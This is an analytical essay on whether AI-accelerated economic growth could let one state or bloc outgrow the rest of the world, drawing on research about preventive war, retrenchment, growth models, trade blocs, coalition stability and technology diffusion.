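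Schweller argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, although leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred to start one. These American decisions fit his claim, but practical doubts could also explain them. Levy thinks the claim is too strong. Israel started the Sinai war of 1956 partly because Egypt was buying arms from Czechoslovakia, and the American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 largely by the fear that Iraq would one day have a nuclear bomb. Levy still finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant. Elected leaders suffer the political damage from a war they start, but they can wait and leave the problem to a successor.

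### How most declining powers respond

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, looked for every case since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by share of world output and stayed down for at least five years. They found eighteen. The most common response was *retrenchment*, or reducing commitments abroad to match reduced means.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 |
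| Fought a war close to the time of the overtaking | 1 to 4 of 18 |
| Retrenched and later regained their rank | 6 of 15 |
| Did not retrench but later regained their rank | 0 of 3 |

The ranges reflect doubtful cases. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent's summary of the study, also reports that declining powers increased military spending by 2.2 per cent over five years, compared with 8.4 per cent for other great powers. They were about a quarter less likely to start a dispute with another state. States that declined faster cut back more, and democracies were about as likely to retrench as other regimes.

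MacDonald and Parent infer that retrenchment helps states recover, but their sample is too small to show this. Only three of the eighteen states failed to retrench. If six of the eighteen had regained their rank by chance, there would be a 27 per cent probability that none of those three was among them.

Their method also makes preventive war look rarer than it may have been. A state enters the data only after a rival has overtaken it, so a war that stopped the rival's rise would not be counted. The data also leave out Germany in 1914, which feared Russia but had not lost its rank in GDP. Zelikow thinks the pair should have looked for periods when governments believed they were declining. He notes that their later book, which cut the list to sixteen cases, includes no Chinese decline, despite the disasters of the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. China became more aggressive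 during the Great Leap, but after the Cultural Revolution it retrenched and improved relations with the United States. Zelikow expects that a longer list would still show many states retrenching successfully.

A declining state has good reasons to retrench. MacDonald and Parent argue that governments suffer in competition with other states if they keep paying for commitments they can no longer afford. According to Defense One's (2018) description of their book, most states wanted to stay solvent because they could lose their independence if they went bankrupt. A state can often give up a distant commitment without endangering its own territory, as Britain did when it withdrew its main squadron from the Caribbean. Decline may also prove temporary, while the losses from a war are certain. Levy reports that British leaders appeased Germany in the 1930s largely because they expected its military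 advantage to be temporary and wanted time to rearm.

MacDonald and Parent's finding that faster decline brings more retrenchment does not necessarily contradict the model, in which faster decline leads to war. They measured falls in economic rank, and a state can drop a place without its chance of winning a war changing much. Even the declines they counted as fast may have been too slow to make an attack worthwhile. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about what a power would do if it expected to fall hopelessly behind within a few years.

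### What nuclear retaliation changes

Nuclear retaliation makes c so large that the condition for war needs a correction. The formula assumes that the declining state would still fight later rather than lose the whole prize. If its losses from war would exceed the value of the prize, the state would give up the prize instead.

In the example, a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 6 before the costs of war. If those costs are 5 or more, attacking is worth at most 1, which the rising state can match by conceding the prize for one year. The declining state then has no reason to attack, however much its chance of winning will later fall. Even a state certain of victory would gain nothing by attacking if war cost 9 or more. Few disputed prizes are worth losing several large cities in a nuclear war, and Levy cites Richard Betts's judgement that the likelihood of preventive war was "close to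 zero" for most of the nuclear age.

States have instead used preventive force mainly against countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Attacking becomes much more dangerous once the target has a working arsenal, so a state considering an attack has a clear reason to act before then. A nuclear power might also attack another if it believed it could destroy the other's weapons before they were launched, but being wrong would be catastrophic.

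A declining state's own nuclear arsenal gives it less reason to attack. It may lose influence and trade as its rival grows, but it can expect to keep its independence unless the rival builds effective missile defences. Leaders who expected the rival to build them would fear losing that independence. Until the defences were ready, though, the rival's own weapons would still make war ruinous, so the leaders would have a strong reason to look for options short of war, such as sabotaging the rival's AI programmes.

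## Could AI make growth itself speed up?

A state that grows one or two percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world needs a lifetime or more to outgrow it. But growth rates themselves have risen over history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses estimates that annual growth in world output first reached 0.03 per cent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. He asks whether AI could bring another tenfold rise by 2100, to more than 30 per cent a year.

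Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, without speeding up. A theory of how AI affects growth therefore has to explain both this steady growth and the long acceleration before it.

### Why growth in rich countries has been steady

Output depends on capital, labour and technique. Part of each year's output becomes new machines and buildings, which add to capital. But capital earns only about a third of income, and adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, as it did in the Soviet Union.

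For most of history, richer societies supported larger populations, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Davidson thinks this loop explains the long acceleration in growth. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose.

Ideas have also become harder to find. A common way to describe this is:

growth rate of technique = constant × research effort / technique³

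*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes the exponent of 3 from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020). It means that once technique has doubled, sustaining the same percentage growth takes eight times as much research. In steady growth, technique therefore grows a third as fast as research effort. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technique grows by 1.33 per cent. Capital accumulation raises that by half, so output per person grows by 2 per cent, about what rich countries have seen.

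This steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. Davidson expects growth to slow if population growth falls and nothing replaces the missing researchers, and he considers stagnation as plausible as explosive growth.

### When output can buy workers

If AI and robots could do people's jobs, output could buy labour as well as capital. In the extreme case, machines do all the work and output is proportional to the number of machines:

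growth rate = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − rate at which machines wear out

Suppose such an economy invests 20 per cent of its output, produces 40 cents a year per dollar of machines, and loses 5 per cent of its machines a year to wear. These are roughly the starting values in Jones and Tonetti's model of the American economy. The economy then grows at a steady 3 per cent a year as long as its technology stays the same, so replacing workers does not by itself make growth accelerate. If the machines wore out at 20 per cent a year, as chips and robots might, the economy would shrink.

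Growth accelerates if the machines also get better. When each dollar of machines produces twice as much, growth rises to 11 per cent, and another doubling raises it to 27 per cent. This is superexponential growth, because the percentage rate keeps rising.

Land and minerals limit this, because output can't buy unlimited amounts of them. If they earn a tenth of income and output can buy every other input, the steady growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by a tenth. Technological progress of 1.33 per cent a year would then give growth of 13 per cent. The same progress gives growth of only 2 per cent per person when the input that output can't buy is labour, which earns two-thirds of income. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) reached a similar result with a model in which computers keep getting cheaper and eventually do most jobs. Growth rates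 in his model rise at least tenfold, even though AI doesn't speed up invention.

### When research feeds on itself

The strongest effect comes if machines do the research too. More output then buys more research, which improves technique and raises output again. The strength of this loop is:

G = 1 / (3 × (1 − a))

Here a is the share of income earned by inputs that output can buy, and 3 is the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If G is greater than 1, each round of the loop adds more than the last and growth accelerates. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived a more general condition of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). The table assumes that machines do all the research.

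| What machines do in production | a | G | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what capital does now | 1/3 | 0.5 | Growth fades unless population grows |
| About half of what people do now | 2/3 | 1 | Steady growth without population growth |
| Everything, with a tenth of income going to land | 0.9 | 3.3 | Superexponential growth |

On these figures, an AI that replaced every scientist but no builders or carers would not make growth accelerate for long. This result depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 1 instead of 3, automating research alone would make G 1.5.

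Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds the cost of building the AI. Investment pays for computing power, more computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Investors anticipate these returns, but the model makes very rapid investment more expensive. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among several studies that find explosive growth possible if AI automates both production and research. Davidson reviewed many such models and the objections to them, and calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

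### Does accelerating growth go to infinity?

In many of these models, output reaches infinity on a particular date. A simple curve fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047, according to Davidson, who doesn't take the date literally and warns that the oldest data may be unreliable. Similar extrapolations have failed before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) revisits a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population data and predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their forecast.

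Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains where the infinity comes from. He studies AI capability, not GDP, and starts from the equation that most researchers use:

rate of improvement = k × capability^r

Here k is a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is slightly above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. But in this equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of each round of improvement the *generation time*, and proves that capability can reach infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

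In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case in which computers do all the work of designing faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the computers doing the design are now twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, computers are about 260,000 times faster after five years and double in speed every month from then on.

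Growth can therefore be superexponential without reaching infinity. Ord thinks a likely course is that AI progress speeds up as machines take over the research, settles into a very fast but steady rate once the generation time can't fall further, and levels off near some limit of hardware, algorithms or data. The same reasoning should apply to an economy, where even a fully automated firm would need time to build mines, factories and power stations.

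### Weak links

These models mostly assume that abundant machines can make up for a shortage of people. Jones and Tonetti think they can do so only to a small extent. They put the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so however much the economy produces of any one thing, the scarcest tasks, which they call *weak links*, limit total output. Jones (2026) gives an example from research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

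Suppose that AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and changed nothing else. In Jones and Tonetti's model, GDP would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is those tasks' current share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinite software would add only about 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. Work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third. Making that work infinitely productive would add 18 per cent to GDP if σ is 0.3 and 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple GDP if σ is 0.75.

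Their historical evidence supports the idea of weak links but relies on rough data. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved as fast as they did. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". In their baseline estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

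Jones and Tonetti run their model forward in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent in 2030 and approaches 10 per cent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The real economy is well behind this faster version, in which growth is already 4.2 per cent in 2020. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 per cent in 2026.

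Even permanent weak links would allow a large one-off gain. If people always had to do 5 per cent of tasks and machines became infinitely productive at the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold. A state with a quarter of world output would end up with more than half if no other state shared the gain. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year.

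*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the investor's blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because its author thinks automation will come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The post puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 per cent in 2040, but the figure in their preliminary March version is 9.6 per cent.

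Laws and local opposition can slow automation too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Even if AI could design a new drug in a day, trials would still have to follow patients for months or years.

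### How large are the estimates?

One of the lowest estimates comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He starts with the roughly 20 per cent of work that AI could affect, and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 per cent of it within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. Saving an average of about 14 per cent of the cost of that work raises productivity by about 0.7 per cent in total. Extra investment brings the gain in American GDP to between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent over the decade.

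Acemoglu's method suits AI that helps with a limited set of existing tasks. It leaves out new kinds of work and AI that speeds up research, so it can't rule out accelerating growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 7 per cent in total.

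These are one-off gains in the *level* of output, even when they take ten years to arrive.

| Estimate | What AI does | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Affects 4.6% of work over ten years | 0.9–1.6% of GDP |
| Aghion and Bunel | Similar method, different inputs | About 7% in productivity |
| Jones and Tonetti | Makes software infinitely productive | 1–2% of GDP |
| Jones and Tonetti | Makes all computer-based work infinitely productive | 18–50% of GDP |

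In a survey that Davidson cites, experts on average expected world output per person to grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and all were at least 90 per cent confident that the rate would stay below 5 per cent. But the survey gave them growth data only for the twentieth century and did not ask about advanced AI.

| Forecast or model | Condition | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Davidson | No particular assumption about AI | 2.1% per person to 2100 |
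| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues as before | 2.5% per person in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | All machines improve like computers | 9.6% per person in 2040 |
| Hanson | Computers do most jobs | At least ten times the previous rate |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation arrives early | At least 30% by 2040 |
| Davidson | AI replaces labour in production and research | Over 30%, plausible by 2100 |

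The forecasts differ mainly because they assume different amounts of automation. Few economists dispute that growth would speed up if machines could do everything, including research.

### Is growth speeding up yet?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that growth was about to accelerate. He reasoned that if it were, productivity should be growing faster and capital, especially computers and software, should be earning a rising share of income. Most of his tests, which used data from before the release of ChatGPT, came out negative. Capital's share had been rising, but so slowly that he projected any singularity to be about a century away.

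Since then, firms have invested heavily in AI, though equipment imports offset at least part of the boost to American GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

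Slow growth now is weak evidence about later decades. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation follows its historical pattern, growth looks the same for 75 years whether it eventually explodes or fades. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) similarly concludes from Jones's work that AI could advance rapidly while its effect on total growth looked modest for years.

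Acceleration would probably appear first in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Making algorithms three times as efficient adds about 7 points to the index. They estimate that it also triples the research effort needed to keep improving algorithms at the same percentage rate. The process can therefore sustain itself only if those 7 points increase research effort at least threefold, or by about 15 per cent per point.

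They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

The fourfold gain is probably too high. Surveys of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, also self-reported. Research also needs computing power, so total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity. If people's work accounts for a third of that effort, even a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total by only about 3 per cent a point.

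The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. The contribution of AI is also rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

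The speed-up might not stay self-sustaining for long. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. AI research can also have weak links. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Any further saving has to come from the other process.

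Faster AI research also does not necessarily lead to faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve most quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Much of the work in the economy is harder to check or needs data nobody has collected, so AI could become far better at improving algorithms while GDP kept growing at about its usual rate.

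## Would accelerating growth magnify a small lead?

If AI made growth speed up, a state could outgrow its rivals just by starting slightly larger or slightly earlier. Tom Davidson argues this in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world. He expects economies to grow faster as they get larger, once they can spend their output on AI and robots that do people's jobs. A state with a slightly larger economy would then also grow faster, which would widen its lead.

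The essay gives every country the same equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The equation comes from assuming that an economy's growth rate is k times its output, so when the economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too. In the table, k is 0.03, the leader starts with an output of 1, and the follower starts at 0.8.

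| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3% | 2.4% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 4.6% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.9 | 30% | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 3.8 | 300% | 11.5% | 26 |

For twenty years the leader pulls away so slowly that a rival might not worry. Most of the gap opens in the last three years. Four months after that, the leader's output in the equation becomes infinite, so the equation can describe only the period before some limit takes effect.

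The ratio follows a simple rule:

ratio = 1 + (starting ratio − 1) × number of times the leader's output has multiplied

A leader that starts 25 per cent ahead and grows 100-fold ends up 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 26 times the follower's size.

### The lead in years stays the same

The two economies in the table follow the same growth curve, with the follower always 8.3 years behind. The leader's output reaches 10 in year 30, and the follower's does so in year 38.3. The ratio of their outputs at any moment therefore equals the factor by which the leader has grown over the past 8.3 years. That factor rises from 1.25 at the start to 26 by year 33.

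The same applies to any fixed lag. If a follower is one year behind, the leader is 3 per cent larger when growth is 3 per cent a year, twice as large when output doubles every year, and 4,096 times as large when output doubles every month. Forethought gives the example of a leader that is 50 per cent larger than its rival, a lead of about 14 years at 3 per cent growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and has more than 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output.

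A shorter lead needs faster growth to have the same effect. For a one-year lead to give the leader 99 per cent of the pair's output, output would have to double about every eight weeks. According to the essay, doubling times of weeks are possible at the limits of technology, but physical capital will probably take about a year to double just after AGI arrives. At that rate, a one-year lead gives the leader two-thirds of the pair's output.

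Growth does not have to head towards infinity for this to work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different curve, on which output at time t is:

E(t) = e^(t^n), with n greater than 1

If both powers' output follows e^(t^n) and the leader is ahead by a fixed time c, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is e^((t+c)^n − t^n). With n = 2 and c = 1, this ratio is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2, although output is finite at every date. With n = 1, growth is steady and the ratio never changes. A fixed lag therefore increases the ratio over time only while the growth rate is rising.

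Davidson's simplest version of the argument leaves out copying, but a follower that learns from the leader may not stay a fixed time behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries' AI capability rather than their output. In the model, copying closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, so a wider gap brings faster copying. If the leader advances at a steady speed, the gap settles at a fixed size. At that rate of copying, the follower ends up at most about nine and a half months behind, however fast the leader is moving. Gan chose the model's numbers to illustrate a scenario, so this figure is not a forecast.

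### What happens when growth reaches a limit

Suppose that both economies in the table stop growing when their output reaches 100. The leader reaches that limit in year 33, when the follower is still less than a twenty-fifth of its size. The follower keeps growing and catches up 8.3 years later. The leader would be at least five times as large as the follower for almost nine years, from year 31 to year 40. A lead that size could matter a great deal while it lasted, since the leader might use it to claim resources in space or to prevent the follower from catching up.

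If the leader halts, a follower that depended on copying may take longer than the original lag to catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, and about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from the leader. It needs twelve months to catch up after the leader halts, because there is less and less left to copy. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it could do more of its own research.

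Growth could also stop accelerating but continue. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers this case for poor countries. In its main scenario, the richest economies automate over 15 years until they are growing by about 18 per cent a year, and developing countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. If everyone then keeps growing at the same high rate, the gap remains. If the boost fades, the gap closes because late adopters still get their share of it after the leaders have slowed. The gap also closes if poor countries can copy ideas cheaply enough to grow faster than the leaders.

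### Trade makes the larger bloc the leader

In Davidson's equation, each country's growth depends only on its own output. But countries that trade share machines, materials and techniques, so Forethought argues that the larger trading bloc should grow faster, rather than the larger country. If the United States had a quarter of world output and stopped trading while the other countries continued to trade with each other, those countries together would have the lead. If they initially grew at 3 per cent a year, the equation gives an American share of world output of 14 per cent after 20 years and less than 5 per cent after 30.

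The United States might instead try to exceed half of world output by negotiating favourable terms of trade. Forethought doubts this would work, because a country that would shrink into irrelevance without trade has little leverage to demand better terms. Most countries would also see a deal that kept everyone's share constant as fair. And a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

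Alliances against a strong state often form too late, but the other countries would not need one to keep trading with each other. Firms in France and India, for example, will go on trading unless someone stops them. The leader would have to break up that trade, perhaps by offering each country a better deal in return for cutting off the others.

A state with more than half of world output can stop trading and still widen its lead. How much the lead widens depends on how far its share exceeds half. The table applies the equation to a leader that initially grows by 3 per cent a year and trades with nobody, while all the other countries trade as one bloc.

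| Leader's starting share | Lead in years | Share after growing 10-fold | Share after growing 100-fold | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.4 | 58% | 84% | 2,400-fold |
| 60% | 17 | 86% | 98% | 196-fold |
| 70% | 44 | 93% | 99.3% | 74-fold |

A bare majority of world output is a fragile basis for dominance, because the rest of the world would be less than a year and a half behind. Growth might also run into physical limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a hundredfold rise in world energy use from solar power and finds that the Earth's crust contains enough copper for it. If output could rise only in proportion to that energy, a leader that started with 51 per cent of world output would peak at 84 per cent, and the others would catch up about 16 months later. Output could exceed this limit if machines became more energy-efficient. A leader that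 started with 60 or 70 per cent would depend much less on extreme growth to become dominant.

### No country makes everything

Even a country with most of the world's output would struggle to replace some of its imports. Semiconductors are the clearest example, because their production depends on specialised firms in many countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. Forethought considers what would happen if a leader with more than half of world output suddenly cut off trade and every country's output fell to a third. The leader would still have more than half of world output and could outgrow the others. It might avoid the loss by threatening to cut off trade and negotiating a deal. It could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

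How long a country takes to recover from a sudden break with its suppliers depends on how fast the economy was growing. In the essay's equation, losing two-thirds of output also cuts the growth rate by two-thirds, and regaining the lost output takes nearly three times as long as output previously took to double. That is 67 years if the economy was growing at 3 per cent a year, about three years if output was doubling every year, and about three weeks if it was doubling every week. The equation probably exaggerates the delay at today's speeds, because the country would still know how to use modern technology. Even so, a government would probably find it much easier to cut itself off late in the acceleration than early.

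The assumption that cutting off trade would hurt everyone equally is harder to defend. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output fell to a third of its previous output while everyone else fell only to half of theirs, the two sides would end up equal. Which side suffers more depends on who controls the products that nobody else can make. A supplier such as ASML could also reject poor terms from the leader and wait a few months to sell to the next country that develops similar AI. Before cutting off trade, a leader would therefore need to know how badly each side would suffer, which it could not work out from its total output.

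### A bloc that excludes others could divide again

The United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output, so an alliance could in principle pass the threshold immediately. But its members would have to trust one another. Forethought gives the example of a hundred people who each control 1 per cent of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Once those 49 no longer mattered, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

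Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study a very similar problem in politics. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, they ask which groups can hold power when nobody can make binding promises. A group is stable only if no part of it could expel the rest and then hold power by itself. Suppose the members are almost equally powerful and a majority can always win. A group of two is unstable, because the slightly stronger member can push out the other. A group of three is stable. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be the next to go, so it has no reason to take part. Groups of four, five and six each contain a stable three that could defeat the rest. In a group of seven, three are too few to win, so seven is stable. The next stable sizes are 15, 31 and 63.

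By this rule, the 51 people in Forethought's example would be right to worry, because 31 of them could form a stable majority. But 63 people could safely combine against the other 37, because a stable group of 31 would be one short of a majority of the 63. So the danger of later splits does not rule out a dominant bloc, although the bloc may have to be larger than a bare majority.

The rule changes if one member of an alliance is much stronger than the others. Forethought roughly estimates that the United States produces 25 per cent of world output, and that the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 25.5 per cent. If an alliance of these economies outgrew the rest of the world, the United States would need only a slight further gain to outproduce all its partners combined. It could then outgrow them too, after they had helped it outgrow everyone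 else.

Forethought suggests four reasons why the objection might fail. The members of a bloc might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might help them make promises they could not break. They might be united by an ideology, such as democracy, while no smaller group within the bloc had a similar cause to unite around. And if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop any part from breaking away. Forethought finds the last two most convincing. A shared ideology is less reassuring when one partner is as large as all the others combined, because that partner could dominate them without allies. A single country avoids this problem, but it would have to produce more than half of world output by itself.

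### Could the United States reach 70 per cent?

Forethought thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past half of world output, and compares this with Britain, whose share rose eightfold. For the United States, an eightfold gain would have to apply to the ratio of its output to everyone else's, because eight times its current 25 per cent share would be 200 per cent. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output. By the same method, China's ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it 67 per cent.

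The comparison depends heavily on the start date used for Britain's rise. The eightfold figure is measured from 1500, long before the industrial revolution. The table converts Britain's gains over different periods into odds and applies them to the United States.

| Period of Britain's rise | Gain in Britain's odds | Resulting US share |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.9-fold | 75% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3-fold | 52% |
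| 1760–1870, lower starting share | 2.9-fold | 49% |
| 1760–1870, higher starting share | 2.4-fold | 45% |

If AI did for the United States what industry did for Britain after 1760, the American share of world output would end up just below half, and the argument needs it to exceed half. Even Britain's gain came partly from its population growth and China's decline, not just from industry.

The projection also assumes that the United States could gain on the rest of the world far faster than Britain did. To increase its output eightfold relative to the rest of the world's in 20 years, it would have to grow about 10 percentage points a year faster. AI that could do only office work probably could not produce that gap, because other tasks would limit output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links.

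Forethought also expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most workers and factories are there. If an American AI told German workers how to build robots in a German factory, most of the value might count as German GDP, and the German government could tax it. American companies might receive much of the profit, but that would not by itself raise the United States above half of world output.

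The United States starts with about 15 per cent of world output at purchasing power parity, so multiplying its odds by eight would bring it to about 59 per cent. That is still a majority, but much less secure than 73 per cent.

### National or world output

The claim that a larger country will grow faster is the least certain part of the model, and it has not been true so far. In Forethought's own example, the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's but grows at the same rate. By Forethought's equation, Britain would grow by less than 0.4 per cent a year when the United States grew by 3 per cent, and would be 233 years behind. China had the world's largest economy in 1820, but its economy shrank over the next fifty years.

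The long acceleration in growth is a trend for the world as a whole. An essay from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) suggests that a larger global economy has more capacity to innovate, and notes that useful ideas can spread quickly between places. If each country's growth depends on everyone's discoveries, all countries should speed up together.

Full automation alone would not give larger countries a higher growth rate, because a country with twice as many robots would build only twice as many new ones. A larger country would grow faster only if its size also let it do more research and make better robots, and if it could keep the results from its rivals.

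To test how much this matters in the model, suppose that each country's growth depends partly on its own output and partly on the average output of both countries. The leader again starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8. The table shows where the two countries stand once the leader has grown 100-fold.

| How much growth depends on own output | Leader-to-follower ratio | Time for the follower to reach the leader's current size |
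|---|---|---|
| Entirely | 26 | 8.3 years |
| Half | 4.4 | 5 months |
| One-tenth | 1.4 | 6 weeks |
| Not at all | 1.25 | 4 weeks |

If each country's growth rate depends only on the two countries' average output, the ratio of their outputs never changes, however fast they grow. Even if half of the growth rate depends on each country's own output, the leader ends up about four times as large as the follower, not 26 times. The lead in years also becomes much shorter, because the follower's growth speeds up along with the leader's.

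The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found this flaw in his own earlier argument that a company or state with a lead of a few months to three years could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares two rivals that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance grows. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

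A leader could make its growth depend more on its own output by keeping its discoveries secret. But it would lose the income from selling them, and Kokotajlo warns that rivals who did sell theirs might overtake it.

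## Would technology spread fast enough for others to keep up?

A state could outgrow its rivals much more easily if its discoveries didn't spread to them. Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed to stop its techniques from spreading, but most other countries took generations to use them well. A technique can therefore spread quickly and still benefit the country that invented it for a long time. Over the past two centuries, new techniques have reached poorer countries sooner and sooner, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use them has widened.

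### Why followers can grow faster

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explains catch-up growth by the age of the technology in a country's machines. Suppose a firm in the leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine that was the best available when new. The firm gains 20 years of progress. A firm in a follower country may own a 20-year-old machine that was already 20 years out of date when the firm bought it. Replacing it with the best new model brings 40 years of progress. If machines improve by 2 per cent a year, the leader's new machine is 49 per cent more productive than its old one, and the follower's is 121 per cent more productive. The follower can make this jump only once, so catch-up growth slows as the gap closes.

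Abramovitz tested the idea on Maddison's data for 16 countries from 1870 to 1979. The countries with the lowest output per hour in 1870 grew fastest almost without exception, and the rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97. The pattern reversed between 1938 and 1950, when the more productive countries grew faster, and was strongest after 1950. But all 16 countries were rich by the time Maddison compiled the data, so the sample leaves out countries that fell behind, such as Argentina, and can't show how often countries catch up.

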